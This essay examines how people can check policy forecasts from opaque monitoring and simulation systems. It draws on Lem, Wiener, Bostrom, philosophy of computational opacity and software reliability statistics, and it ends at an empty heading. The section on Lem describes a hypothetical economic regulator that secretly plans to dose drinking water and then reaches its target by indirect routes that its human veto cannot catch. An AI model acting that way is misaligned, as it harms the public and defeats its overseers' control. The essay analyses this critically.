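# Checking what complex monitoring systems say about the consequences of action

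## The problem and its parts

A monitoring system is a computerised system that collects data about some part of the world, estimates its present state and often forecasts, recommends or acts. Governments and companies use such systems to run power grids, control borders, follow epidemics, audit accounts and watch for missiles. No one person fully understands the larger ones. An engineer may know the sensors and an economist the model, but neither knows all the steps and assumptions that matter to the result, and to that extent the system is *opaque* to both.

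Opacity does little harm when a system's output is about something a person can go and look at. It matters much more when the output is a policy forecast, a statement of what will happen if somebody takes a particular action, such as closing the border, raising the tax or shutting down the line. Whoever has to decide would like to check the forecast before acting. The natural way is to check the reasoning behind it, but nobody can do that with an opaque system. The problem is therefore how to check a system's claim about what an action will do when nobody understands the whole system.

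### From sensor to outcome

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the British company Faculty built an early warning system for the National Health Service (NHS). *Governing in the Age of AI* (Macon-Cooney, Kakkad and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system gave the service's crisis managers daily figures on current and forecast patient demand and capacity for all 215 NHS trusts (the bodies that run the hospitals), down to single beds. Faculty co-wrote that report, so this is the builder's own account, but the design is typical. Sensors supply data, software uses the data to estimate the present state, and a model uses that estimate to produce a forecast, which supports a recommendation. Somebody acts on the recommendation, and an outcome follows.

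Each link can fail in a different way. Suppose the "sensors" are wards reporting their beds. A ward may report late, or count a bed as free when no nurse is there to staff it. The software that estimates the national situation has to fill in missing returns, and it may count a patient in transfer twice. A forecasting model fitted to last winter's illness may be wrong if a new variant spreads. The recommendation also depends on a view of what counts as better, which data can't supply. Given the same forecast, a program set to minimise empty beds would move different patients than one set to minimise deaths. The hospitals may then carry out only half of the advice, a week late. Finally, the outcome may be good by luck, or bad for reasons unrelated to beds.

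A bad outcome does not show which link failed, and errors can go unnoticed when the outcome is good. If the wards overstate their free beds and the model overstates demand, for example, the two errors may cancel for months. Even if each of the five links before the outcome were sound 95 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, the whole chain would be sound only about 77 per cent of the time. Real links are not independent, because errors in the estimate of the present carry over into both the forecast and the recommendation. The chain also forms a loop, since the action changes what the sensors will read next.

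### Three kinds of claim

Macon-Cooney and colleagues say AI can let decision-makers at the centre of government see frontline data in near-real time, forecast what comes next, and simulate the effects of different decisions before taking them. These are different kinds of claims, though they read like increasing amounts of the same benefit, and each would need different evidence to settle it.

"The hospital has eleven free beds" is a claim about the present. Its *ground truth*, the actual state or outcome against which one can compare a report or forecast, already exists, and somebody can check it by counting the beds. Checking a claim about the present is not always this easy. For example, nobody has a count of the border crossings that every sensor missed. "The hospital will run out of beds on Thursday" is a claim about the future, and one can check it simply by waiting until Thursday.

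The claim that the hospital will not run out *if it postpones routine surgery* is a policy forecast, and waiting is no longer enough to check it. Y(a) is the outcome if the hospital takes action a, and Y(b) is the outcome if it takes b instead. If it takes a, we observe Y(a) but never Y(b), which is then a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened under an action that nobody took. The claim that a is better than b is about the difference between the two outcomes, and we can only ever observe one of them. The more options a system compares, the larger the share of its forecasts that go untested, so if it compares a thousand options, 999 forecasts are never tested.

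A system's *track record* consists of the past forecasts that somebody has compared with ground truth. It is the most familiar substitute for understanding the system, and a good one for many tasks. Macon-Cooney and colleagues propose building a track record deliberately in government casework, a scheme they call "earned autonomy". A new AI tool first works as a shadow, reaching its own decision on each case while an official decides separately. Once it has proved accurate, it becomes a helper, whose suggestions an official signs off. A mature tool decides most cases alone, and officials review a random tenth of them. The scheme is sensible, but the shadow stage treats the official's decision as ground truth, so a tool can advance by repeating officials' mistakes. The scheme also depends on a large supply of similar cases, which a benefits office has but a finance ministry considering a once-in-a-generation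 tax reform does not.

A model's record on one kind of claim does not carry over to another. For example, a model might forecast demand for hospital beds very well from cough syrup sales, but this would not mean that banning cough syrup would reduce that demand.

### Lem's economic regulator

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem gave an early and unusually exact statement of the difficulty in *Summa Technologiae* (1964; English translation by Joanna Zylinska, University of Minnesota Press, 2013). The argument is in the fourth chapter, in the sections "The Dangers of Electrocracy" and "Cybernetics and Sociology".

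Lem approaches the problem through a steel mill proposed by the cybernetician Stafford Beer. The mill's control system would restore its own balance after every disturbance, and a board of owners would make the general decisions. Lem doubts that the board settles much. The controller would still lay off workers or cut pay whenever the optimum required it, and nobody could get answers from it about the social consequences at every stage. One could then set a larger machine, the economic regulator, over the smaller ones to impose labour law and fair dealing on them. Lem tries in good faith to make this regulator safe.

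The regulator is a "black box", a device that people use for its results without knowing how it works. It learns from its errors, and it may act differently when the same situation recurs. Lem thought this kind of ignorance extended beyond thinking machines. *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* (Brown, 2026) quotes his remark that no living person understands the design principles of all the devices our civilisation uses.

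Suppose that after many swings the regulator has brought the economy into balance, and its forecasting part detects that the population is growing faster than the means to provide for it, so living standards will start to fall, next year or in thirty years. The regulator also receives data about a chemical, harmless to health, that leaves women able to conceive on only a few days a year instead of more than a hundred. It computes a solution, which is to put traces of the chemical into the drinking water, and to do so secretly, because people who knew would drink from rivers and wells instead.

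Lem includes two safeguards. The regulator's program requires it to publish every change it intends to make, and a human advisory body holds a "safety brake". The advisory body sees the plan for the water and stops it, so the safeguards work up to this point.

But few plans will be so plain, and Lem expects that in the great majority of cases the advisers will not know whether to brake. If they brake too often, nothing is left of the regulation and society falls into chaos. It is also unclear whose interests they represent. Lem's example of such a body is the United States Congress, which braked President Kennedy's plans for health care and pensions. Meanwhile the regulator keeps looking for other ways to reach the same target. It may favour late marriages or make small families financially advantageous. If these fail as well, it will find a less direct method.

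Lem's example of the roundabout is a medicine against tooth decay. It causes a mutation that lowers fertility only when combined with a second one, caused by a hair-loss medicine that men have been taking for years. The regulator detects a correlation between use of the tooth medicine and slower population growth, and notifies the advisory body. The advisers test the medicine on animals and find no effect on fertility, because the animals take nothing for hair loss. The medicine spreads, both mutated genes become common, and the birth rate drops.

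Nobody has broken a rule here. The regulator has published all the information it had, which was a correlation. It has no information about genes, mutations or the joint effect of two drugs, so it has none to disclose. In Lem's words, "it will not know itself what exactly it is doing". A duty to publish covers only what the system represents somewhere in its workings, and this system did not represent the harm.

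The advisers had the correct warning and rejected it because of a competent experiment on the wrong population. They had no reason to single out the two medicines for testing together, since a country with a thousand medicines in use has 499,500 pairs of them and about 166 million triples. Vetoes also have a selection effect. Each one removes a plan that the advisers could recognise as harmful, so if the regulator keeps searching, the plans that get through will increasingly be those whose harm the advisers cannot recognise.

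Lem invented the case and admits that it is crude, but he cites thalidomide, the sedative that had recently turned out to cause birth defects, as a sign that it is not far-fetched. He calls the whole argument a *reductio ad absurdum* of the regulator, which seems too strong. The story shows that publication and a veto can both function and still let a disaster through, but not how often this would happen or that no further check would help. A survey of human births, grouped by medicines taken, might have caught this one. Human governments also act without knowing the remote effects of what they do, as Lem grants in the case of a human manager. The machine adds a wide search, through millions of phenomena, for anything that moves the target, whether or not anyone knows why.

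In "Cybernetics and Sociology", Lem gives more general reasons not to let such a machine rule. A regulator that takes over an existing society cannot change what that society treats as untouchable, such as private ownership, and the fewer options it has left, the closer it comes to keeping order by force. A regulator also works best when each part of the system has only the information it needs, but people want to know about the whole. Finally, a society's goals change, so a machine that matched them at the start may later work against them.

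He concludes that scientists should use such machines to model social processes and to study questions too complex for unaided people, while the decision and the plan of action "should always remain in human hands". This is hard to dispute as advice about power, but it doesn't solve the problem of checking. Even when the decision is theirs, as it was for the advisers in the story, people who rely on a model's forecast still have to judge that forecast.

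### Wiener on speed

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who gave cybernetics its name and whose warnings about unpredictable machines Lem cites, worried about cases where people have too little time, unlike Lem's advisers, who had plenty. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) allows that people may in principle eventually understand any machine they make. But they may do so long after the machine has finished its task, when their criticism is correct but useless. As modest evidence, he cited checkers programs that learned from past games and could beat the man who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play.

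Being able to switch the machine off does not solve this. Wiener compares the operator to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls because his body sends no signal of its position. An operator may likewise have a working switch but lack the information he needs to know when to use it. In another of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory runs for maximum output, and the owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. People have to notice the problem, understand it and stop the machine before the damage is irreversible, so even a process that takes months can be too fast for them. Wiener argues that if they cannot do this, they had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

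He also saw that a track record from real events may be unavailable when the stakes are highest. Nobody could train a machine for nuclear war on real wars, because fighting enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. The machine would have to train on war games, and it might then find a policy that wins on points under the rules of the game but destroys the country.

### Two roles proposed today

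In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) worries that some future invention will make mass destruction so easy that a few people who wanted to could devastate civilisation. He argues that to prevent this, states would need to watch everyone closely enough to intercept the first preparations. He sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes suspicious scenes to an officer, who can ask for an explanation or send a drone or the police. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost about US$140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world output in total.

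Bostrom does not say that anyone should build the system he sketches. The paper gives no overall verdict, and he told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that it "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". People would have to trust the system's classification, which is a forecast of what a person will do if nobody intervenes. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit such an act and be beyond deterrence. At one in a million, a population of eight billion would include 8,000 such people. A classifier that missed none of them but wrongly flagged one harmless person in a thousand would flag eight million harmless people, a thousand for each dangerous one. When the police do step in, there is usually no way to check the forecast, because nobody will see whether the attack would have happened.

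People would also have to trust the system's owners. Bostrom himself writes of "turnkey totalitarianism" and suggests a design in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and each official sees only the information they need. He leaves open whether anyone could achieve this in practice.

The Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, proposes a more everyday role. Its 2024 report with Faculty (Macon-Cooney et al.) calls for a "National Policy Twin" by 2030. This platform would combine data from all departments into a "single source of truth", model hundreds or thousands of policy options instead of the four or five officials now compare, and rank them by impact, cost or trade-offs. After a policy starts, officials would assess its effect against "modelled 'counterfactuals'".

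This requires people to trust one set of shared assumptions. The report presents an end to tedious debates over assumptions as a benefit of the platform, but those debates are one of the few ways that outsiders who cannot follow the model can scrutinize it. Evaluation against a modelled counterfactual has a similar weakness. If the model that recommended the policy also estimates what would have happened without it, an error in the model can make both the forecast and the evaluation wrong. The proposal includes pilot schemes with citizen volunteers, which would produce real outcomes for comparison, though volunteers may differ from everyone else.

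In September 2026 the Institute returned to the subject with *Leading in the Age of AI*. The National reports that it calls for simulation at the centre of government, so that leaders can test the probable consequences of a policy before committing to it. People would still make the decision and choose which risks to accept, and Lem also left these choices to people. Reputation alone is unlikely to win support for the scheme. In a YouGov poll that The National cites, 78 per cent of Britons had no confidence in AI companies to develop the technology responsibly, and four in five lacked confidence in governments' ability to regulate it. A minister could reject any option on the list, but would depend on the simulation to estimate what each of the others would have done.

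## Why no single person can follow such a system

A minister who has to rely on a simulation might reasonably ask for somebody to go through it and report back. Philosophers of science have argued for some twenty years about whether this only requires enough money, or whether some programs couldn't be checked this way on any budget. The answer affects what a government should ask for instead.

### Opaque to whom, and when

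In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know at t every epistemically relevant element of the process. An element is epistemically relevant, roughly, if it bears on whether the result is justified. Opacity in this sense depends on the person and the time. A forecast of hospital beds may be opaque to the minister but not to the analyst who wrote the model, and it may be opaque to a new analyst in March but no longer in June.

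Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to X if X, given the kind of being it is, could never know all the relevant elements. Time and training can remove ordinary opacity but not essential opacity. He thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to people, because the computations are too fast and intricate for any person or team to retrace or understand in practice. A hundred mathematicians can divide up a long proof and each vouch for a part, but Humphreys holds that the opacity of computation has very different sources from that of a long proof.

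Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that a program's size, rather than its speed, prevents a person from following it. A modern computer does even a trivial sum too fast to watch, but anyone can inspect it afterwards in the log. Checking a long run line by line, however, could take more than a lifetime. This seems right for a scientist without a deadline. But for an official who has one, the t in the definition is that deadline, and Wiener's worry about correct criticism that arrives too late still applies.

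The phrase "relevant element" causes more trouble, because a simulation can be divided into steps in several ways (Beisbart 2021, *Opacity thought through*). If the steps are large, such as the state of the model atmosphere on each date, a scientist can know them and the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that all of them are relevant. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2019) avoids this problem, in Beisbart's summary, by counting a simulation as opaque if nobody can check its correctness by hand. A comparable case is the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, in which a machine had to check more than a thousand map configurations.

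Beisbart finds even this too narrow, because it leaves out understanding. Someone could be certain that a program solved its equations correctly and still have no idea why the sea level in the model rose by 44 centimetres instead of 20. He proposes calling a method opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. On this view, people can make a system less opaque without making it transparent, which is the more useful way to think about the systems that governments have.

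### Secrecy, training and scale

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three reasons a system can be opaque: a company or state keeps it secret, the person looking at it lacks technical training, or its machine-learning algorithms are hard to follow because of their nature and the scale at which they work.

Secrecy and complexity can both make a program a black box, but they call for different remedies. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) cites it as a black box because its owner keeps it private, though its documentation indicates that the formula is not too complex to understand. A court order could quickly end that kind of opacity. For the defendant, though, it makes little difference whether the supplier won't explain the program or nobody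 can, and a supplier has an obvious motive to conflate the two.

Scale, unlike the other obstacles, remains a problem even after full disclosure to experts. Programs contain branches, points where the program does one thing if a condition holds and another if it does not. For example, if a ward's return is missing, the program estimates the number of beds, and otherwise it uses the return. One branch gives two paths through the program, two independent branches give four, and n independent branches give 2ⁿ. Forty branches give about 1.1 trillion paths, which would take a person some 35,000 years to check at one path per second. Three hundred branches give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ paths, or some twenty billion for each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms usually estimated to be in the observable universe.

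Three hundred branches is not many. A general circulation model, which climate scientists use, has several million lines of code, according to Jebeile and Crucifix (2020) in *Multi-model ensembles in climate science*. Loops increase the number of paths further, because each repetition can add new ones. In *Automatically Computing Path Complexity of Programs*, Bang, Aydin and Bultan therefore define path complexity as a function that gives the number of paths up to any chosen length.

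The figure can also mislead. Real branches often depend on one another, and many paths differ in ways that don't affect the result. Testers do not try to run them all. In a method that the American standards institute NIST describes, the number of tests for a module equals its "cyclomatic complexity", which for 300 two-way branches in a row is only 301. That is enough to exercise every decision both ways, but it may miss a fault that needs two unusual conditions at once, such as Lem's two medicines, which were harmless apart. If the tests consist of one ordinary run and 300 others that each change a single branch, none of them tests any of the 44,850 possible pairs of changes.

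### Many authors, most of them gone

One person could read a million lines of code in about 350 working days, at ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, but would also have to know what the lines mean. In a climate model, they represent knowledge from dozens of scientific subfields. Yale Climate Connections' *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think* (2025) states that no individual scientist fully understands all of a model's inner workings.

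People made this complaint before climate models reached this scale. In "Science and the Compulsive Programmer", a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum (1976) describes the programmer as "a creator of universes for which he alone is the lawgiver". That description fits one person writing one program, but a later chapter, on "incomprehensible programs", deals with large systems that teams build over many years. By the time an organisation starts to use such a system, most of the original programmers have left or moved on. Weizenbaum saw that this also makes the system hard to reform. When nobody understands the whole, any substantial change may break it, so people only add to it, and each addition leaves the next person with more to understand.

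In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, an MIT master's thesis supervised by Weizenbaum, Rosenberg (1980) argues that there is a strong relationship between how incomprehensible a system is and how much people have to trust it. This is awkward for the person overseeing the system, who has to trust it more as they become less able to check it.

Organisations could prevent much of this by requiring programmers to write down their reasons for each line of code. This would help a great deal with a tax office's accounts, but less with systems whose parts no longer have separate reasons for being there.

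### When nobody can say which part is wrong

Engineers usually manage large systems by building them from modules. Each module does one job, so someone can check it separately and others can then use it without looking inside. A climate model has modules for the atmosphere, oceans, sea ice, vegetation and so on. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argue in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* that this strategy fails for models this complex. They call the result confirmation holism, meaning that observations test the model as a whole rather than its individual modules.

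In *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, Lenhard (2016) traces the breakdown to practices that modellers can't entirely avoid. One is parameterisation, the use of a simplified formula for something the model cannot compute directly, such as individual clouds. Another is tuning, or adjusting the numbers in those formulas until the whole model agrees with observations. A third is kludging, which Creel explains as adding code that makes the model work but has no theoretical basis.

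Tuning can hide errors. Suppose an error in the cloud module makes a climate model half a degree too cold. The modellers don't know this, and they adjust the sea-ice module until the global temperature comes out right. The sea-ice module now has an error that makes the model half a degree too warm. Comparing the model with the temperature record shows only that the two errors add up to zero, which would also be true if they were −2 and +2 degrees, or if both modules were perfect. Now suppose a colleague corrects the cloud module. The model becomes half a degree too warm, and the modellers would naturally suspect the new cloud module, even though it is the part that has just improved. Separate measurements of clouds, where they exist, would show that the correction was right, but a model has many modules, and modellers have spent years adjusting most of them to fit one another.

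Lenhard and Winsberg conclude that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to understand such models analytically, which means saying how much each part contributes to the successes and failures of the whole. The conference abstract *Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022) applies this to some recent models that had failed to give an appropriate value for equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. It is an open question whether scientists can repair such models piece by piece if nobody can say which piece is responsible for the failure.

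"Impossible" may be too strong. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, replies that scientists do succeed in diagnosing errors, and suggests that they have a tacit working knowledge of how their models behave. He recommends that they state in advance which errors they expect and compile a list of known ones. This is a good answer for the modellers, but it helps an outside overseer less, because the overseer cannot inspect the tacit knowledge of a few experts either.

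### Numbers that nobody chose

A programmer typed each kludge for some purpose, even a poor one, but nobody chose the numbers inside a neural network this way. The simplest network, the perceptron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs one if the sum passes a threshold and zero if it doesn't. Modern networks combine very many units of this general sort. People wrote the training program that adjusts the weights until the network does well on examples, but they didn't write the procedure that the network ends up following.

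Creel notes that, at least for smaller networks, an observer can trace how every unit responds to an image and predict the final classification. The observer would still not know why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each unit contributed. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg making a similar point about a glass of water. A computer that followed every molecule would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody would know how to find the turbulence or the temperature in it. Some researchers therefore look for larger patterns inside AI systems, including signs of what information a system has stored.

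Creel's own example, the sorting of collision data at the Large Hadron Collider, is a kind of monitoring system. The detectors register 600 million particle collisions a second, and the sorting procedure discards all but 100. When she wrote, physicists on one of the experiments were considering deep learning for the sorting, and nobody would be able to reconstruct why the network kept one collision and dropped another. Some physicists called this a nightmare. They could re-examine collisions that the network wrongly kept, but not those it wrongly discarded, because that data would be lost. Any system that filters the data people would later use to judge it has the same problem.

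### The algorithm, the code and the run

Since nobody can see everything, it helps to specify what one wants to see. Creel distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm (functional transparency), of how the code carries out the algorithm (structural transparency), and of a particular run, including the hardware and data (run transparency). She argues, against Humphreys and against Lenhard and Winsberg, that having one kind of transparency does not guarantee having the others.

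Two of her cases show that a person can understand the algorithm and still miss faults in the code or the run. In the first, cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model with two standard software packages. They knew which algorithm they wanted, but comparing the results uncovered coding errors that their field had not noticed. In the second, cosmic rays flip bits in the hardware of telescopes on high-altitude balloons and corrupt the data. Someone who completely understood both the algorithm and the code could still miss this fault, because it occurs only when the program runs.

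Someone checking the earlier forecast that a hospital will not run out of beds if it postpones routine surgery would have to look at the algorithm, the code and the run. In the algorithm, they would want to know whether postponed patients disappear from the model or some return as emergencies. In the code, they would check whether the program subtracts these patients once or twice. For the run, they would want to know how many of the 215 trusts had sent in their figures that morning and what the software put in place of the missing ones.

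Creel does not rank the three, since their value depends on the task. For someone checking one forecast, the run is probably the place to start. Every forecast comes from a particular run, and an operator can make it inspectable fairly easily by keeping the inputs, settings and program version. But the run is not enough for a policy forecast. As with the cough syrup, the checker also has to know whether the algorithm represents a cause or only a correlation. Knowing which part of a model makes it accurate does not settle this. Creel mentions a model by the economist Ray Fair in which a strong economy predicts that the party in power will win re-election. Tracing the model's success to its economic component does not show what causes the win.

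### A fact or a choice?

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, thinks that treating opacity as something that happens to people who build large systems, as this section has so far, excuses them. In his view, somebody always decided that the system was fit for a purpose, and that person either had reasons or should have had them. Others can examine those reasons even when they cannot follow the mechanism, so "no system is wholly inscrutable". Kroll calls it malpractice when the makers apply a learning algorithm to data without considering what it should capture.

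Kroll describes two ways of understanding a system without following every step. One is to examine its design: who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how they established that the finished system meets the requirements. The other is to examine its inputs, outputs and outcomes. Journalists at ProPublica did this with COMPAS and, as Kroll reports, found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Outsiders therefore learned something important about a system whose owner kept the formula private, but they did not learn how it worked. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has objected that a model which reproduces COMPAS's scores need not reflect how COMPAS calculates them.

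Kroll accepts that learned systems are generally difficult to understand mechanically, that there are mathematical limits to what anyone can establish by analysing software, and that no audit is guaranteed to uncover the mechanism. But he argues that designers can work around these limits. Aircraft systems are also complex, yet their makers give robust guarantees of safety. In his view, if nobody can examine a system, it is because somebody chose to build or buy it that way.

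A defender of essential opacity can accept nearly all of this and reply that it concerns something else. A design document records what the makers meant the program to do, but it does not reduce the number of paths or enable anyone to survey the steps. Durán (2019), in *Computer simulations in science and engineering*, explains essential opacity by imagining a person who stops a simulation halfway and looks inside. She could not reconstruct how it got there or predict what it would do next. Perfect records of the design goals would not help her do either.

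Humphreys's claim is about the steps of a computation and Kroll's is about the reasons for relying on it, so both can be true of the same program. Researchers do disagree about whether a comprehensible system could have done the same job. Beisbart reports that Julian Newman, another critic of Humphreys, thinks appropriately built software may avoid opacity, whereas Lenhard regards some tuning and kludging as inevitable in complex simulations. There is a similar disagreement about machine learning. Doboszewski and Elder report that Rudin thinks experts willing to do the extra work can generally build an interpretable model of comparable accuracy, while some physicists expect a trade-off between performance and interpretability. The question is partly empirical, and the answer may well differ from task to task.

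### Black boxes in astronomy

In recent work on black holes, Doboszewski and Elder ask when opacity does any harm. They compare an opaque method that works with one that fails. In the successful case, 11,482 volunteers searched images from the Hubble space telescope and identified 1,488 asteroid trails. Astronomers trained a neural network on these results and ran it over the full archive. It found 2,487 possible new trails, and the astronomers confirmed 1,701 of them.

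Nobody can explain how the network recognises a trail, but Doboszewski and Elder think this doesn't matter here, because people supplied the training examples, experts examined what the network found, and a person could in principle do the whole job by eye. However, the experts left about a third of the finds unconfirmed, and examining finds does not reveal how many trails the network missed. The credit seems to belong more to the whole procedure than to the network.

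The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide array of radio telescopes, has produced an image of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. To interpret the image, astronomers simulate hot plasma in a strong gravitational field, without using machine learning. They compared their simulations with eleven observed properties of the source, and none of the standard models matched all eleven. Two passed the remaining nine tests when the astronomers set aside the two that measure how the source varies over time. Six more experimental models passed every test at first, but each failed at least one in longer simulation runs.

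Doboszewski and Elder consider this opacity harmful because the astronomers cannot tell where the fault lies. The models may leave out some physics, somebody may have measured or applied one of the eleven properties wrongly, or the simulation may predict that property badly for purely numerical reasons. Lenhard and Winsberg found a similar difficulty in climate models.

Doboszewski and Elder conclude that scientists may trust an opaque method when other methods independently check its results, and that there is then little need to make it explainable. They are sympathetic to computational reliabilism, the view that a process can deserve trust because it mostly gives the right results. They also grant that opaque methods raise fewer social problems in astronomy than elsewhere. A defendant whom COMPAS rates as dangerous may have a right to know why, and a good success rate does not explain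 his rating.

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that no one can follow every step of a large simulation and that outsiders can still learn something about it. They disagree about whether a supplier who cannot explain a result has failed in a duty or reached the limit of what anyone could explain. If the supplier has failed in a duty, a health ministry can refuse to buy the system until the supplier does better. If no one could explain the result, refusing means going without the forecast, and the ministry has to decide whether independent checks are a good enough substitute for an explanation. Such checks were good enough for the asteroid trails because a second person could look at the same photograph. But a ministry that postpones surgery on a model's advice cannot observe what would have happened that winter if surgery had gone ahead.

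## What testing and proof can establish

A ministry that has given up on following a system's steps can still trust it because it works. People trust lifts and aspirin on this basis, and it would be odd to hold software to a stricter standard. But anyone who relies on a system will use it in cases that nobody has seen yet, and a run of successes is weaker evidence about those cases than one might expect.

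### How many trials it takes

Suppose a system fails on some unknown share of cases, and a tester wants to show that this share is below p. If the true failure rate were p and the trials were independent, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ. If the true rate were higher, the chance would be lower still. The tester therefore runs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

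n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p this is about 3/p, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | At one trial a day | At one trial a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 month | 29 years |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 months | 299 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8 years | 2,995 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 8,200 years | 3 million years |

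A spam filter that handles a thousand messages an hour can complete 2,995 trials in an afternoon, provided someone can identify which messages were spam. A finance ministry that makes one large decision a year would need about 3,000 years. The requirement of 2,995 trials assumes no failures, and allowing for one raises it to about 4,700.

The 95 per cent means that a system with a failure rate of one in a thousand would pass by luck only one time in twenty. It is not the probability that a system which passes is good. If twenty suppliers each submit a system with that failure rate, on average one will pass, and the ministry will buy it.

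It also matters whether the trials are independent. The NHS early warning system produced forecasts for 215 trusts every day, enough to reach 2,995 forecasts in a fortnight, but all those hospitals faced the same virus in the same weather. If the model was wrong about how fast a new variant spread, it was probably wrong nearly everywhere at once. Two weeks of forecasts may therefore be little better than a single trial as evidence of how the model performs when the disease changes.

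### Very high reliability

Regulators commonly require an airliner to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, a much stricter standard than one failure in a thousand. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

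In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to show by testing that a system has only a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester with one copy of such a system would wait 1,141,550 years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

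Testers normally repair a program whenever it fails, but extrapolating from its improvement may not avoid a long wait. Butler and Finelli tried such an extrapolation with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to less than 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear.

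Progress slows like this because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to rule this out except to run the program for a long time again. If a supplier retrains a monitoring system every month, the current version never has more than a month of testing behind it, unless there is some independent reason to think the changes harmless.

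They also consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without failure. On their analysis, the observer should put the chance of it running for another s hours without failure at t/(t + s). After 1,000 good hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one in two, and the chance of another million is about one in a thousand. Anyone more confident than this must be relying on something other than this run, and should be able to say what it is. The developer's past successes do not add much. By a similar formula, if a method has produced ten good systems out of ten, the chance that the next will also be good is 11/12.

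Software can be very reliable. The Bell telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But tests could not have shown beforehand that the switches would meet that limit.

Faster computers have solved part of the problem. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives only one input a month but takes a tenth of a second to process it, a tester could in theory establish extreme reliability in 16 days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that extensive simulated testing has become feasible, but add that people then have to worry about the "oracle", the means of judging whether each answer is right. A tax forecast has to be checked against what happens in the economy, so although a computer can produce a million forecasts overnight, it may take five years to find out whether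 one of them was correct.

Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed numerical limits that others have attributed to them, because what people can show depends on the system and the evidence. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

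All these calculations depend on future cases resembling the tests. Suppose a spam filter passes its 2,995 trials, and then a tenth of its messages start to come from a source that was absent from the test. The trials support a failure rate below 0.1 per cent only for the other nine tenths. The filter could fail on every message from the new source, so the overall rate could be as high as 10.1 per cent. Spammers make this worse because they look for messages on which the filter fails.

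### An alarm for rare attacks

Systems that watch for missiles or outbreaks have a further difficulty, which is that the event they watch for hardly ever happens. Suppose an alarm detects 99 per cent of attacks and goes off by mistake on 0.1 per cent of quiet days, and attacks come on one day in 10,000. Over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, there will be one attack on average, which the alarm will almost certainly catch, and about ten false alarms. The chance that a given alarm is real is

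(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 per cent. Better detection would barely change this. If the alarm never missed an attack, the figure would rise only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent. For half of its alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall tenfold.

The percentage of days on which the alarm was right is an even worse guide. This alarm is right on 99.90 per cent of days, but an alarm that never goes off would be right on 99.99 per cent.

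The alarm is still useful because the probability of an attack rises about 900-fold when it sounds. That is an excellent reason to check a second sensor, but far too little to justify a counterattack. Operators have had to make that distinction during false alarms.

The 99 per cent detection rate would itself be hard to establish. To show that the alarm misses fewer than one attack in a hundred, the operators would need to see it catch 299 attacks in a row, which would take about 8,200 years at one attack per 10,000 days. They can measure the false alarm rate within about a decade, because most days have no attack. To measure the detection rate, they have to stage attacks, and the result then applies only to attacks like the staged ones.

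Even good figures for both rates would not establish how much safer the alarm makes people because, as Littlewood and Strigini note, that also depends on how it presents its warnings and how well its operators are trained. They think a new alarm is easy to assess only if it behaves almost exactly like the old one.

### What a proof covers

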